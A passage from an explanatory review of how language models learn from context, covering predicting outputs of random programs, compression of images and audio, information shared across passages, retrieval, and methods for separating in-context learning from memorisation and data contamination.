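Grau-Moya and colleagues approximated this predictor by training networks on the outputs of random programs. They used a simple language with seven instructions and stopped each program after 1,000 steps. Nobody can calculate the ideal code length for these outputs, so they compared the networks with an upper bound based on the length of the program that generated each output, after removing some obviously useless instructions. All the networks beat this bound, which is loose but uses information that the networks didn't have. The transformers also became slightly more accurate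 at tasks they hadn't been trained on, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, which suggests that they learned something reusable from the random programs.

In 2025, a theoretical computer scientist tested the opposite case, whether a model trained on text can predict program outputs, in a one-week project with GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. The researcher used 10,000 binary outputs of random programs, written as digits separated by commas, and counted only the probabilities of 0 and 1. The baselines were a transformer trained on such outputs and Markov models fitted to 10,000 separate outputs.

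The specialised transformer did best, but not by much. All the GPT-2 models easily beat the Markov models, which barely improved with a longer memory. Larger GPT-2 models weren't consistently better than smaller ones, though they seemed to have a slight advantage on long sequences. The specialised transformer had trained for only about a tenth as long as the one it was modelled on, so its small lead doesn't mean that GPT-2 was close to ideal.

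Some of GPT-2's advantage could come from copying, because the test did not mask repeated passages. According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, random programs mostly produce simple or sparse outputs. If a program prints the same ten bits in a loop, any model with induction heads can predict the output by copying earlier bits, while a Markov model with a memory of three bits may fail to.

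Even if copying turned out to be unimportant, good predictions of program outputs might show only that the model has an expressive internal language for representing its guesses about patterns. Suppose that simple patterns correspond to far more of the possible guesses in that language than complicated ones do. Then a model that guessed at random until something fitted would still favour simple patterns, much as Solomonoff's weights do. It wouldn't need to search the language in a clever way or carry out anything like Solomonoff's calculation.

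### Patterns in coin flips and DNA

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, studied how a text-trained model moves from one hypothesis to another. They asked GPT-3.5 models to continue a list of supposedly random coin flips that repeated a short pattern such as 011. The models continued short lists with random-looking flips, but switched rather abruptly to repeating the pattern when given more flips. GPT-3.5's answer when asked whether a sequence was random changed just as sharply.

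An abrupt change in predictions is weak evidence that the model selects one hypothesis at a time rather than averaging over several. Bigelow and colleagues argue that it suggests selection because averaging would change the predictions gradually, but averaging can also change them abruptly. Suppose a predictor gives the pattern 011011… a prior weight of 1/1,024 and gives the rest to a fair coin. Each matching flip doubles the odds in favour of the pattern, so its weight is about 3% after 5 flips, 50% after 10 and 97% after 15. Whether GPT-3.5 selects or averages, it had surely learned repetition in training, and copying is enough to continue a repeating pattern.

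Rules that transform an input are a better test, because the answer need not appear earlier in the text. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) used 100 rules for turning one string of eight bits into another. One rule reversed the string, so 10100000 became 00000101, and others flipped every bit or combined two simpler operations. The model read several examples of a rule and then had to transform a string that wasn't among them. For every trial, the researchers replaced 0 and 1 with two random symbols, so the model couldn't rely on having seen the same examples in training.

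They tested Qwen3 language models of up to 14 billion parameters and Evo2 models of up to 40 billion. Evo2 was trained mainly to predict the next letter of DNA. For both, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples doubled. Evo2 gained more than Qwen3 from extra examples but less from larger model size. Evo2's result is more striking because its training data contained no instructions, worked exercises or prose.

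A model can answer correctly on some of the 100 rules by copying. One rule leaves the string unchanged. Another outputs eight 1s or eight 0s depending on which bit is in the majority, so a model can be right by repeating an earlier answer. Evo2 was best at direct copying and local changes. Qwen3 was better at rules that depend on a single bit or on a summary of the whole string, where success is harder to explain by copying.

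A predictor that knew the list of 100 equally likely rules would usually need only a few examples to find the right one, because picking one rule takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits and a single eight-bit answer can provide up to 8 bits of evidence. The models' slow, steady improvement suggests that they had many more candidates to rule out or used the examples inefficiently. Breslow and colleagues measured how often answers were exactly right, not code length, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. The results also can't show whether a model built a rule from familiar operations or already knew the whole rule.

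### Compressing images and sound with a text model

The best-known evidence that text-trained models can adapt to unfamiliar data comes from Delétang and colleagues. In 2023, they used Chinchilla 70B to compress a gigabyte of photographs and a gigabyte of recorded speech. They cut the photographs into greyscale patches of 32 by 64 pixels, with one byte per pixel, and the speech into pieces of the same size, 2,048 bytes. The model started each piece with no memory of the previous ones.

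That restriction severely limits ordinary compressors, which save space by finding repetitions over long distances. The researchers therefore ran these compressors on whole files as well as on the same pieces. The table gives the compressed size, excluding the size of the model, as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, whole file | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 |
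| gzip, pieces | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 100.1 |
| LZMA2, whole file | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 |
| LZMA2, pieces | 50.0 | 62.4 | 38.2 | 100.0 |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, pieces | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 103.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B, pieces | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |

(The abstract of the paper's first version gives 43.4% and 16.4% for Chinchilla on images and speech, and these figures still circulate.)

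Cutting the data into pieces more than doubled the size of LZMA2's output on Wikipedia and made its compression clearly worse on images and speech. Gzip also did worse on text and speech, but slightly better on images. A comparison on pieces alone would therefore overstate the language models' advantage. But Chinchilla also beat both compressors when they had the whole file. It beat the specialised formats too: PNG, which compressed images to 58.5% of their original size, and FLAC, which compressed speech to 30.3%.

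The random data serves as a control, since no compressor can shrink it on average. Chinchilla's output for it was slightly larger than the original. The savings on images and speech must therefore come from regularities in the data. Exact repetition can't explain all of these savings, since gzip saved much less on the same pieces.

Chinchilla's compression rate fell along the sequence, so the context helped. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and a model that had learned from text that successive numbers are often close together could apply the same rule to bytes. It would then be using the context to estimate how smooth this particular patch was. Part of the fall must also come from the model adjusting to data that wasn't prose. Delétang and colleagues didn't compare a patch preceded by a related one with the same patch preceded by an unrelated one, which would have separated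 the effect of estimating smoothness from the effect of adjustment. They also mention a small chance that some images or recordings had appeared in the training data, encoded as text.

The small transformer in the table had 3.2 million parameters and was trained only on Wikipedia text. It more than doubled the size of the images and the speech, which means it kept making confident predictions that suited Wikipedia and hardly adapted.

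A larger study suggests that narrow training data wasn't the only reason for this. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained transformers of up to about 20 million parameters on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio, or on mixtures of them, then tested them on new collections of each kind. On kinds of data they had trained on, the models beat the standard compressors even when the models' own size was counted. The best one compressed audio to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. On kinds they hadn't trained on, the models failed to beat standard compressors. Training on two kinds didn't help much with the third, so variety alone was not enough at this scale.

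Models start to compress data unlike their training data at some size between 20 million parameters and the billions of Llama 2 and Chinchilla. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* points out that the larger models also had more, and more varied, training data, so size may not be the only cause. The review leaves open whether the large models have learned to generalise to new sources, or whether their training data is so broad that images and sound, written as bytes, are not really new to them.

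## Do models use what related documents share in ordinary text?

Nobody knows the rule that generates newspaper reports, so we can't calculate how many bits an ideal predictor would save on one report after reading another. Researchers have instead used language models to estimate how much information neighbouring passages share, and changed what models read to see which shared features help them predict text. The estimates suggest that passages share plenty of information that models could use. Much of the models' gain from it seems to come from repeated words, but some clearly comes from other features.

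### How much neighbouring passages share

Chen and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and from books published before 1919, cut each one in half and used Llama 3.1 405B to estimate the mutual information between the halves. By both of the methods described earlier, the corrected saving and the comparison with mismatched halves, the information grew as a power of the passage length L, up to thousands of tokens:

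I(first half; second half) ∝ L^β.

*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* reports exponents β from about 0.57 to 0.76, depending on the model, the collection and the estimator. When Chen and colleagues cut the passages unevenly, they got exponents of about 0.6 to 0.83.

An exponent between 0 and 1 means that longer passages share more information in total but less per token. With β = 0.6, a passage ten times as long has about four times as much shared information, or 40% as much per token. A rule with a fixed number of unknowns, such as a coin's bias, would give only logarithmic growth. Text therefore seems to resemble the third chain that Bialek and colleagues simulated, in which there is always more to learn.

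It matters that the estimates cover whole passages and not just pairs of distant tokens. Chen and colleagues give the example of a text that repeats one randomly chosen token forever. Any two tokens in it share a lot of information, however far apart they are, but two long halves share no more than two adjacent tokens do.

The November 2026 measurements in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* cover much longer stretches of text, up to about 100 kilobytes. Four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters gave exponents of 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific documents.

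This approach is circular, because the researchers use the same kind of model they are testing to measure what passages share. If the model's probabilities are wrong, the estimate can be too high or too low. Agreement between models is only mildly reassuring, because models trained on similar text may well miss the same things.

*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* partly avoids this problem by using a lower bound that would hold even if the model's probabilities were wrong. For each passage, the researchers computed the saving from its real past and from each of 288 randomly chosen pasts. They then, in effect, subtracted the random pasts' savings, giving the most weight to the largest. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-35B. The last column assumes 4.1 bytes per token, the median for the books.

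| Length of past and of future | Books (bits) | Scientific documents (bits) | Books, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 KiB | 101 | 107 | 0.40 |
| 16 KiB | 600 | 599 | 0.15 |
| 64 KiB | 1,282 | 1,089 | 0.08 |

The figure for books grows 12.7-fold while the length grows 64-fold, an exponent of 0.61, so the growth law still holds after the correction. The figures aren't guaranteed, because a sample of 288 pasts could miss a rare one that fits extremely well. If they are roughly right, neighbouring stretches of a book share at least this much information, and the model used it.

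### What the growth requires of a model's memory

A model can use the first half of a passage only through what it has stored when it reaches the second half, so its memory must hold at least as many bits as it uses from the first. Chen and colleagues derive the L²M condition from this requirement, under which a model's memory must grow at least as fast as L^β to keep up with longer texts. Transformers meet the condition automatically because they store a set of numbers for every token. A state-space model has a memory of fixed size, so it must eventually fall short unless developers make the model larger.

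Chen and colleagues tested this by training transformers and Mamba models, a type of state-space model, on passages of 4,096 tokens from the old books. A transformer with 125 million parameters and a Mamba with 130 million did about equally well early in a passage, but the transformer did better later on. A transformer with 355 million parameters did worse than a Mamba with 790 million early in a passage but matched it later on.

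These results fit the condition, but a lack of space probably doesn't explain them. The 1,282 bits in the table are only about 160 bytes, and the passages in this experiment were much shorter than 64 KiB. A likelier reason is that a model can't predict which details will matter later, so it has to store far more than it will use and then find the right part. The condition is also only a minimum, as Chen and colleagues point out, so a model can have enough memory and still use it poorly.

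### What distant text contributes

All of these figures describe single documents and include copying. Scheibner and colleagues found a hint that repetition matters. As the context grew, their models predicted a growing share of tokens with near certainty, while their uncertainty about the rest fell slowly. The two effects contributed about equally to the overall fall in uncertainty. Repeated names would produce this near certainty, but other things might too, and the researchers didn't check which tokens were involved.

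*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) interprets the same curves differently. It assumes that at long contexts, code length falls mainly because the reader is still working out the text's "effective grammar", the rules that generate it. The paper derives a formula from this assumption and fits it to Scheibner and colleagues' data. But we would also expect a slow, smooth fall if more and more names and phrases became available to copy, so the curve alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

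Changing the distant text is more informative. In one experiment in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, the researchers split the preceding text into chunks of 24, 240 or 2,400 tokens and shuffled all but the last chunk. This kept every word and nearly every short phrase, but the estimated information grew more slowly than with the original text, and the loss was greatest with the smallest chunks. The models must therefore have been using more than the distant vocabulary. However, part of the loss may occur because models rarely see shuffled text in training and may predict less well after it, which is why the researchers avoided complete scrambling.

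None of these studies masked repeated phrases, which would be the natural next step. Until someone does, the growth law is good evidence that models use distant text, but only weak evidence that they infer anything from it.

### Retrieved passages

Retrieval is closer to the case of the two flood reports because the helpful text comes from another document. RETRO, the model in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), splits a text into chunks and searches a large database for passages similar to the current chunk. *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency* (2025) explains that similar passages probably have similar continuations, so the text that follows the retrieved passage should help predict the next chunk.

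The RETRO researchers compared the loss at each token with and without retrieval. The difference is much the same measure as the token-by-token saving in the compression test. For each token, they also marked the length of the run of text ending there that appeared in the retrieved passages. Some of the large savings were on specific facts that the retrieved passages contained. But when the database contained parts of the test documents, RETRO could "dramatically exploit such leakage", which is copying on a large scale.

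*Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) compared the drop in perplexity for each chunk with two measures of the chunk's similarity to the retrieved text: the share of tokens they had in common, and their similarity in meaning, as judged by a separate model. The drop correlated considerably more strongly with shared tokens.

This is fair evidence that RETRO relied heavily on wording, but it doesn't prove that the saved bits were copied. Passages that share facts usually share words too, and the two measures correlated at about 0.5. The comparison was also between whole chunks, so it can't show whether the savings fell on the shared words. In *Retrieval-Pretrained Transformer* (2023), a model that retrieves chunks from earlier in the same long document gained most when it found a chunk rated as especially helpful, but it gained something even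 without one.

These experiments are old, and RETRO processed retrieved passages through special layers, whereas current models usually get them in the prompt. The news articles that Guo and colleagues tested in 2026 are more like the flood reports. At least 31% of the article pairs had a high saving and low phrase overlap, but nobody has yet masked the phrases that did recur.

### Related documents in training

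Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence. If these documents are often unrelated, a model may learn to ignore other documents in its context. Chen and colleagues say that the developers of Llama 3.1 blocked attention between packed documents, while those of DeepSeek V3 didn't. They suggest this difference as one reason why DeepSeek gave lower estimates of shared information on long passages, but the two models differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

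Related neighbouring documents should have the opposite effect. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report that Shi and colleagues found in 2023 that placing related texts together during training improved in-context learning. Chen, Zhao and colleagues then asked what in ordinary training text teaches a model to learn from context at all.

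### Parallel phrases

Their answer is "parallel structures", pairs of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar pattern. In their example, an article on infant mortality contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "Infant mortality in 2013". Someone who has read the first phrase would expect the second to end with a year, even though the second doesn't repeat the first.

To find such pairs automatically, they took GPT-2 Small and trained it for one step on the earlier phrase. They then measured how much this helped it to predict the last token of the later phrase:

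strength = log p(token after the training step) − log p(token before it).

This is very similar to a context saving, except that the model learns from the earlier phrase by updating its weights instead of reading the phrase in its input. The model trained on 128 earlier phrases at once to save computing time. The phrases in the strongest pairs were 343 tokens apart on average.

In the strongest pairs, the researchers replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random token, and they trained GPT-2 models further on the altered text. They then tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or recognising synonyms, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. The table shows average accuracy for two model sizes, in percentage points above random guessing.

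| Tokens replaced in the training text | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 38.6 |
| Randomly chosen tokens | 34.9 | 42.6 |
| Parallel phrases | 16.7 | 24.3 |
| Parallel phrases, but not repeated ones | 20.8 | 28.6 |
| Other tokens that distant context helps to predict | 28.1 | 37.6 |

Averaged over four model sizes, removing parallel phrases lowered accuracy by 51.1%, while replacing the same number of random tokens lowered it by 1.5%. The models had lost the ability to pick up a task from the prompt, but they hadn't become worse at the tasks themselves. After fine-tuning on 128 examples, GPT-2 Large reached 59.6% without parallel phrases and 60.0% with random replacements.

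In the fourth row, which matters most for the question of copying, the researchers left a pair alone if both phrases ended in the same two tokens. The text therefore still contained the repetitions that teach a simple induction head, but accuracy fell by 37.9% on average. It fell by 81.8% on a task that only required copying the input, which suggests that models learn even to copy partly from looser parallels. This fits well with the HAPAX experiment, in which a model trained with little incentive to copy could still learn most abstract tasks from examples.

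For the last row, the researchers scored each token by its context saving, which is how much more probable the token became when the model could see all the preceding text instead of only the last few words. When they replaced the highest-scoring tokens, except those in parallel phrases, accuracy fell by only 17.5%, so a large saving on a token does not reliably indicate that the token helps a model learn to use examples.

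The test did not exclude all repeats. Two phrases that end in the same word after different words still counted as parallel, so some of the removed pairs may have taught the models to copy single words. The random tokens may also have taught the models to ignore patterns in their context, which would hurt accuracy more than never having learned them. Chen, Zhao and colleagues wanted this effect because they couldn't afford to train models from scratch, but it probably exaggerates the importance of parallel phrases. Accuracy also fell less in larger models, by 71% in the smallest and by 37% and 38% in the two largest, which had at most 1.6 billion parameters.

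### Learning from many examples

A prompt with a thousand examples of one task is a simple case of many texts that share a rule. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2025) tested such prompts on tasks like Banking-77, in which a model sorts customers' questions into 77 categories such as "lost or stolen card". Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 1,000 raised the average accuracy of a long-context version of Llama 2 7B on five such tasks by 36.8 percentage points.

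The model might be combining the examples into an increasingly exact idea of each category. Or it might just be finding a few examples that resemble the new question and reusing their labels, in which case more examples help by making a close match more likely. Bertsch and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by limiting which examples could influence each other. They divided the examples into blocks and let each example attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block. The new question could still attend to all the examples.

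On Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples were enough for 95% of the normal accuracy. At a reasonable fixed block size, adding more blocks still improved accuracy greatly. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from looking up relevant examples rather than from encoding many examples together. In support of this, they also found that choosing examples that share words with the question raised accuracy by 51.5 points when there was room for only one example, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500 examples, when the model could find relevant ones itself.

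This seriously challenges the idea that models infer a rule from everything they have read, but the experiment is weaker evidence against it than the conclusion suggests. With blocks of 50, an example could attend to as many as 199 others. Information from examples outside that range could also reach it indirectly, because each layer of the network can pass on what the previous layer collected from neighbouring blocks. The new question could attend to all the examples at once, so the model could still combine them at the end. The small transformers that learned Markov chains could have estimated probabilities in this way.

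Simple lookup also can't explain all of Bertsch and colleagues' results. With blocks of fewer than 10 examples, accuracy was near zero, although the question could still attend to every example. On another task, with 151 categories and 1,169 examples in the prompt, sorting the examples by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points. If the model were only finding the closest match, the order should hardly matter. Apparently an example helps much more when the model has read it near examples with different labels, perhaps because the contrast shows which features count.

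Looking up an example by its meaning is also more than copying in the narrow sense. In the invented warehouse, a model could predict the shelf letter for a kettle by matching it to "hinge K", since both products are metal. This would use structure that the lists share, without inferring a general rule for metal. The compression test wouldn't distinguish this from inferring the rule, because both save the same number of bits. A better test would use a rule that no single example reveals. Suppose each line gives a parcel's weight and its postage, which is a fixed fee plus a rate per kilogram. One line isn't enough to determine the fee or the rate, so a model has to combine at least two lines to predict the postage for a new weight exactly.

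### Translating from a grammar book

A grammar book contains both rules and examples, so researchers can test which a model uses. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer and colleagues (2023) gave language models reference material on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The models learned to translate to some extent, but not as well as a person who had studied the same material. Kalamang is almost absent from the web, so the models can't have memorised much of it in training, and most of what they knew about it must have come from the prompt.

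In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock and colleagues (2024) separated the grammar book's explanations from its translated example sentences. Almost all the improvement came from the example sentences. This agrees with Bertsch and colleagues' results, since a model can translate many words by finding an example sentence that contains them.

The models may still have learned some grammar from the example sentences, which follow the rules that the book explains. They seem to have been bad at applying rules they had only read about. The choice of task also matters, because a translation with the right words in the wrong order can still get a fairly good score. Aycock and colleagues found that a summary of the language's grammatical features did help with tasks that depend more directly on grammar, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

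## How can use of the context be told apart from recall of training data?

Unlike material in Kalamang, most texts have been online for years, and a model may have memorised some of them. Memorisation can make the context saving too small or too large, depending on how easily the model recalls text B without the context.

### A famous book and an unpublished one

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They slid a window along each book, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would generate exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%. That corresponds to a code length of at most 10 bits for the 50 tokens, or slightly more in practice, because the model could choose only from the 40 most likely tokens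 at each step.

New fiction takes far more bits. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) measured how well models compress newly published English fiction. Llama 3.1 8B reduced it to 9.9% of its original size, which is about 160 bits for 50 tokens at four bytes per token.

Most of the models Cooper and colleagues tested hadn't memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that it could output nearly the whole book from just the first few words.

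Suppose text A is one chapter of a novel and text B is the first 500 tokens of the next chapter. The figures below are invented, except that text B from the unpublished novel, taken alone, needs about as many bits as new fiction does.

| Novel | B alone (bits) | B after A (bits) | Saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, fully memorised | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Famous, half memorised | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
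| Unpublished | 1,600 | 1,450 | 150 |

A model that has fully memorised the famous novel recognises B within a few words, so A can save almost nothing, even if the model uses context well. A model that has only half memorised the novel may need a long passage before it can continue the text from memory, and A provides one. The saving is then four times as large as on the unpublished novel, although the model may have learned nothing from A except which book it was reading. The unpublished novel is the only case where the saved bits must come from A, for example from its characters and style, and some of that saving may still come from copying.

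An ideal predictor would gain much less from a cue that identifies the text, at most about 30 bits if the text is one of a billion equally likely ones. Real models can gain more than that because they can be slower to recognise a text.

### Examples that trigger recall

Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues observed cued recall directly in GPT-4 (*Memorization in In-Context Learning*, 2024). They split items from four public datasets in two, gave the model the first part of each item and asked it for the second. They did this with and without other items from the same dataset in the prompt. With no other items, GPT-4 reproduced 11% to 16.5% of the items exactly or almost exactly, depending on the dataset. With 200 other items, it reproduced 24% to 75%.

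The examples came from different items, so they didn't contain the missing text, but they might have helped the model guess it. In one dataset, the first sentence of an item was "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful" and the second was "Pete is very successful". Anyone who has seen a few such pairs could guess that the second sentence replaces the pronoun with a name. The rate reached 75% on this dataset, so some of the increase there may come from inference. Guessing is a less likely explanation for another item, in which GPT-4 completed "How many cubic feet of space does a" with "gallon of water occupy?"

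### Contamination detection by context

Examples can also make text harder to predict. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect to test whether a model was trained on a dataset. Its method, CoDeC, measures the average log-probability of each sample's tokens, first with the sample alone and then with another random sample from the same dataset before it. It skips the first ten tokens, where the change of text could distort the result. The score is the percentage of samples that become harder to predict, meaning that their context saving is negative.

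The extra sample usually helps on an unseen dataset because it gives the model information about what the data looks like. A model that trained on the dataset already has this information, and Zawalski and colleagues suggest that the extra text disrupts its memorised patterns.

In tests on 13 models with public training data, CoDeC gave a randomly chosen training dataset a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one 99.9% of the time, compared with 75.7% for a method that used only the loss. Training datasets nearly always scored above 80% and unseen ones below 60%. CoDeC was also tested on Qwen 2.5, whose developers had deliberately trained it on the training questions of a school mathematics benchmark. It gave those questions a score of 100% and the benchmark's test questions 27%.

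The method fails in several situations:

- If a dataset consists of near-identical samples, the score is about 0% whether or not the model trained on it, because the model can copy.
- Models that scored below 20% on each of four unrelated datasets scored around 50% on a mixture of them, because a random sample from the mixture was often no help.
- Unseen data that resembles the training data can score as high as 60%. One example was an old book that Project Gutenberg had only recently added, tested on models that had trained on other Gutenberg books.
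- GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on everything. Its training for chat and reasoning had made it try to end the text and start a dialogue, and its confidence fell even when the context was the same text.

CoDeC probably detects familiarity with a kind of text more than memory of particular passages. In OLMo 7B, the scores for training and unseen data had separated after about 2% of training. The score also describes a whole dataset, so a low score makes cued recall less likely but can't rule it out for a particular pair of flood reports.

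Examples from the same dataset helped GPT-4 to recall text but made memorised text harder to predict for the models in the CoDeC tests. A likely reason is that GPT-4 had only a fragment of each item and needed the examples to identify the dataset, while the CoDeC models could already recognise the text. Differences between the models may also matter.

An unrelated text can also be a misleading baseline because it can disrupt recall. *ReCaLL* (2024) reports that putting an unseen text first lowers the probability of training texts more than that of other unseen texts. Suppose a memorised magazine report takes 60 bits alone, 50 after the newspaper report on the same flood and 90 after a report on a strike. The newspaper report appears to save 40 bits compared with the strike report, but 30 of those bits are there only because the strike report disrupted recall.

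ReCaLL uses the effect to detect training data by comparing a text's log-probability with and without the unseen prefix. *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (2024) points out that this requires some texts that the researchers already know are unseen.

### The shortest prompt that produces a text

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, look for the most efficient cue. Their adversarial compression ratio is

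number of tokens in the text / number of tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model output it exactly.

Under one definition, a model has memorised a text if a prompt with fewer tokens than the text can make the model produce it, so that the ratio of text length to prompt length is above 1. For example, the four-token prompt "urgesTOBE quote!" produced the 12 tokens of "To be or not to be, that is the question", a ratio of 3. An algorithm searches for such prompts by changing tokens until the model outputs the text. It then tries a prompt one token shorter if it has succeeded, or five tokens longer if it has failed.

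These are the results for Pythia 1.4B:

| Text | Average ratio | Share memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Famous quotations | 1.17 | 48% |
| Wikipedia sentences from the training data | 0.58 | 8% |
| News published after training | 0.40 | 0% |
| Random tokens | 0.21 | 0% |

A ratio above 1 is good evidence that the weights contain the text, since no unseen text reached it. But a short instruction can produce some texts, such as the numbers from 1 to 1,000, without any memorisation. Schwarzschild and colleagues treat such cases as a grey area.

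A low ratio is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorised a text. The search may miss the shortest prompt, so the true ratio can be higher than the measured one. The method also requires an exact copy, but partial memorisation can save hundreds of bits in encoding a text even if the model can't reproduce it exactly. Despite its name, the ratio compares lengths in tokens and doesn't measure compression in bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a four-token prompt can carry 62 bits, more than a good language model needs to encode 12 tokens of ordinary English.

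### Memorisation in bits

*How much do language models memorize?* does measure memorisation in bits. It compares the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. For a text x, the number of memorised bits is

L_ref(x) − min[L_ref(x), L_model(x)].

If a passage takes 160 bits to encode with the reference model and 40 with the tested model, the tested model has memorised 120 bits of it. The answer to a long multiplication that both models can work out takes few bits with either, so it hardly counts as memorised.

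To measure how much a model can store, the researchers trained small transformers on random strings, which can only be memorized. They stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar test with random labels and got 0.78 bits per parameter for its own transformers, so the figure depends heavily on the set-up.

Even the higher figure implies that models can't memorise most of their training data. A model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits, which is 0.002 bits per token if it trained on 15 trillion tokens. But a novel of 100,000 tokens takes only about 320,000 bits, so the model could hold around 90,000 such novels if it stored nothing else. Cued recall is therefore a serious concern with famous texts that appear many times in the training data, and probably a minor one with a local newspaper report that appeared once.

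If the reference model has also memorised the text, this method misses the memorisation. If the reference model is a worse language model, the method counts some of the other model's general skill as memorisation. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) makes a fairer comparison between two models trained in the same way, one with the text and one without it.

*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* uses a stricter test for memorisation. A text counts as memorised only when the model's loss on it falls below the lowest loss that a model trained without that text ever reaches. Common strings seemed to be memorised first under a fixed loss threshold but last under the stricter test, because a model can learn a lot about them from other strings built by the same rules.

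The same comparison would work for a context saving. If having A in the context saves 600 bits on B in a model that trained on B, but only 150 in an otherwise identical model that didn't, about 450 bits come from having trained on B. The other 150 can't be recall of B, provided that the developers also removed quotations, paraphrases and translations of B from the second model's training data. But training a large model twice to test one text is extremely expensive.

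A second model isn't necessary when the data come from an artificial source of known entropy. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, Shin and Kim (2026) trained transformers repeatedly on the same sample from a Markov chain. The loss on that sample fell far below the chain's entropy rate, which only memorisation can explain.

### Text written after training

Researchers can also avoid the problem by using new text. For *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan and colleagues collected fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code in July 2026 and tested 80 models on them. They also measured how compression changed along each scientific paper. The table shows how many percentage points the compressed size changed between the second kilobyte of a paper and the stretch from 16 to 32 kilobytes.

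| Model | Change |
|---|---|
| Falcon-H1-7B | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | −1.7 |
| RWKV7-G1J-7.2B | −1.3 |

Qwen3 came out in 2025, so it can't have memorised papers written in 2026, yet its predictions improved by roughly half a bit per token as it read them. A substantial improvement therefore doesn't require recall of training data. But papers repeat their own terms and notation, and later sections may be easier to predict for other reasons, so the result doesn't show how much the model inferred.

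Tan and colleagues note that a recent publication date doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen the text, so using new text makes cued recall much less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Comparing old and new texts doesn't reliably measure recall either. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) found that LLaMA and Llama 2 compressed text from October 2017 to January 2020 about equally well. LLaMA did much worse on text from after its training period, while Llama 2 stayed steady until its training data ended in September 2022. The models may have memorised older texts, but they were also unfamiliar with new names and events. That unfamiliarity could make a context saving larger on new text, because A would supply information the model lacked.

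Another option is to restrict the training data. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TimeCapsule*, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model only on texts from 1800 to 1875. They built it for historical interpretation, but a compression test could use the same approach. Almost everything written since 1875 would be new to the model, apart from quotations of older texts.

Only a long enough text drawn at random after training, as in the tests with artificial sources, rules out cued recall without such exceptions.

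### Tasks made of random tokens

*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) used random tokens to test the suggestion that in-context learning is mostly memorisation. In one task, the model saw a random pattern, some unrelated tokens and then the pattern again, and had to predict the token that had followed it the first time. Harder versions inserted different random tokens into the pattern each time. In another task, examples showed the model that it should pick the token at a certain position, such as the second of four. In a third, the model had to label a sequence by which of two tokens it contained. The table shows accuracy in percent.

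| Task | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a ten-token pattern | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Continue it with ten random tokens inserted | 70.7 | 93.7 |
| Pick the first of four tokens | 77.8 | 87.8 |
| Pick the second | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| Pick the third | 29.7 | 33.8 |
| Pick the last | 90.1 | 99.1 |
| Label a sequence, ten distracting tokens | 66.9 | 71.8 |

The models can't have memorised these sequences, so the high scores are convincing evidence that in-context learning isn't all recall. But the highest scores are on tasks that a model can solve by copying. Picking the second or third token requires a simple rule about position, and on those tasks the models did only slightly better than choosing one of the four at random, or worse. Both models are old, and Niu and colleagues counted correct answers, not bits, so a weak grasp of the rule could still have saved some bits.

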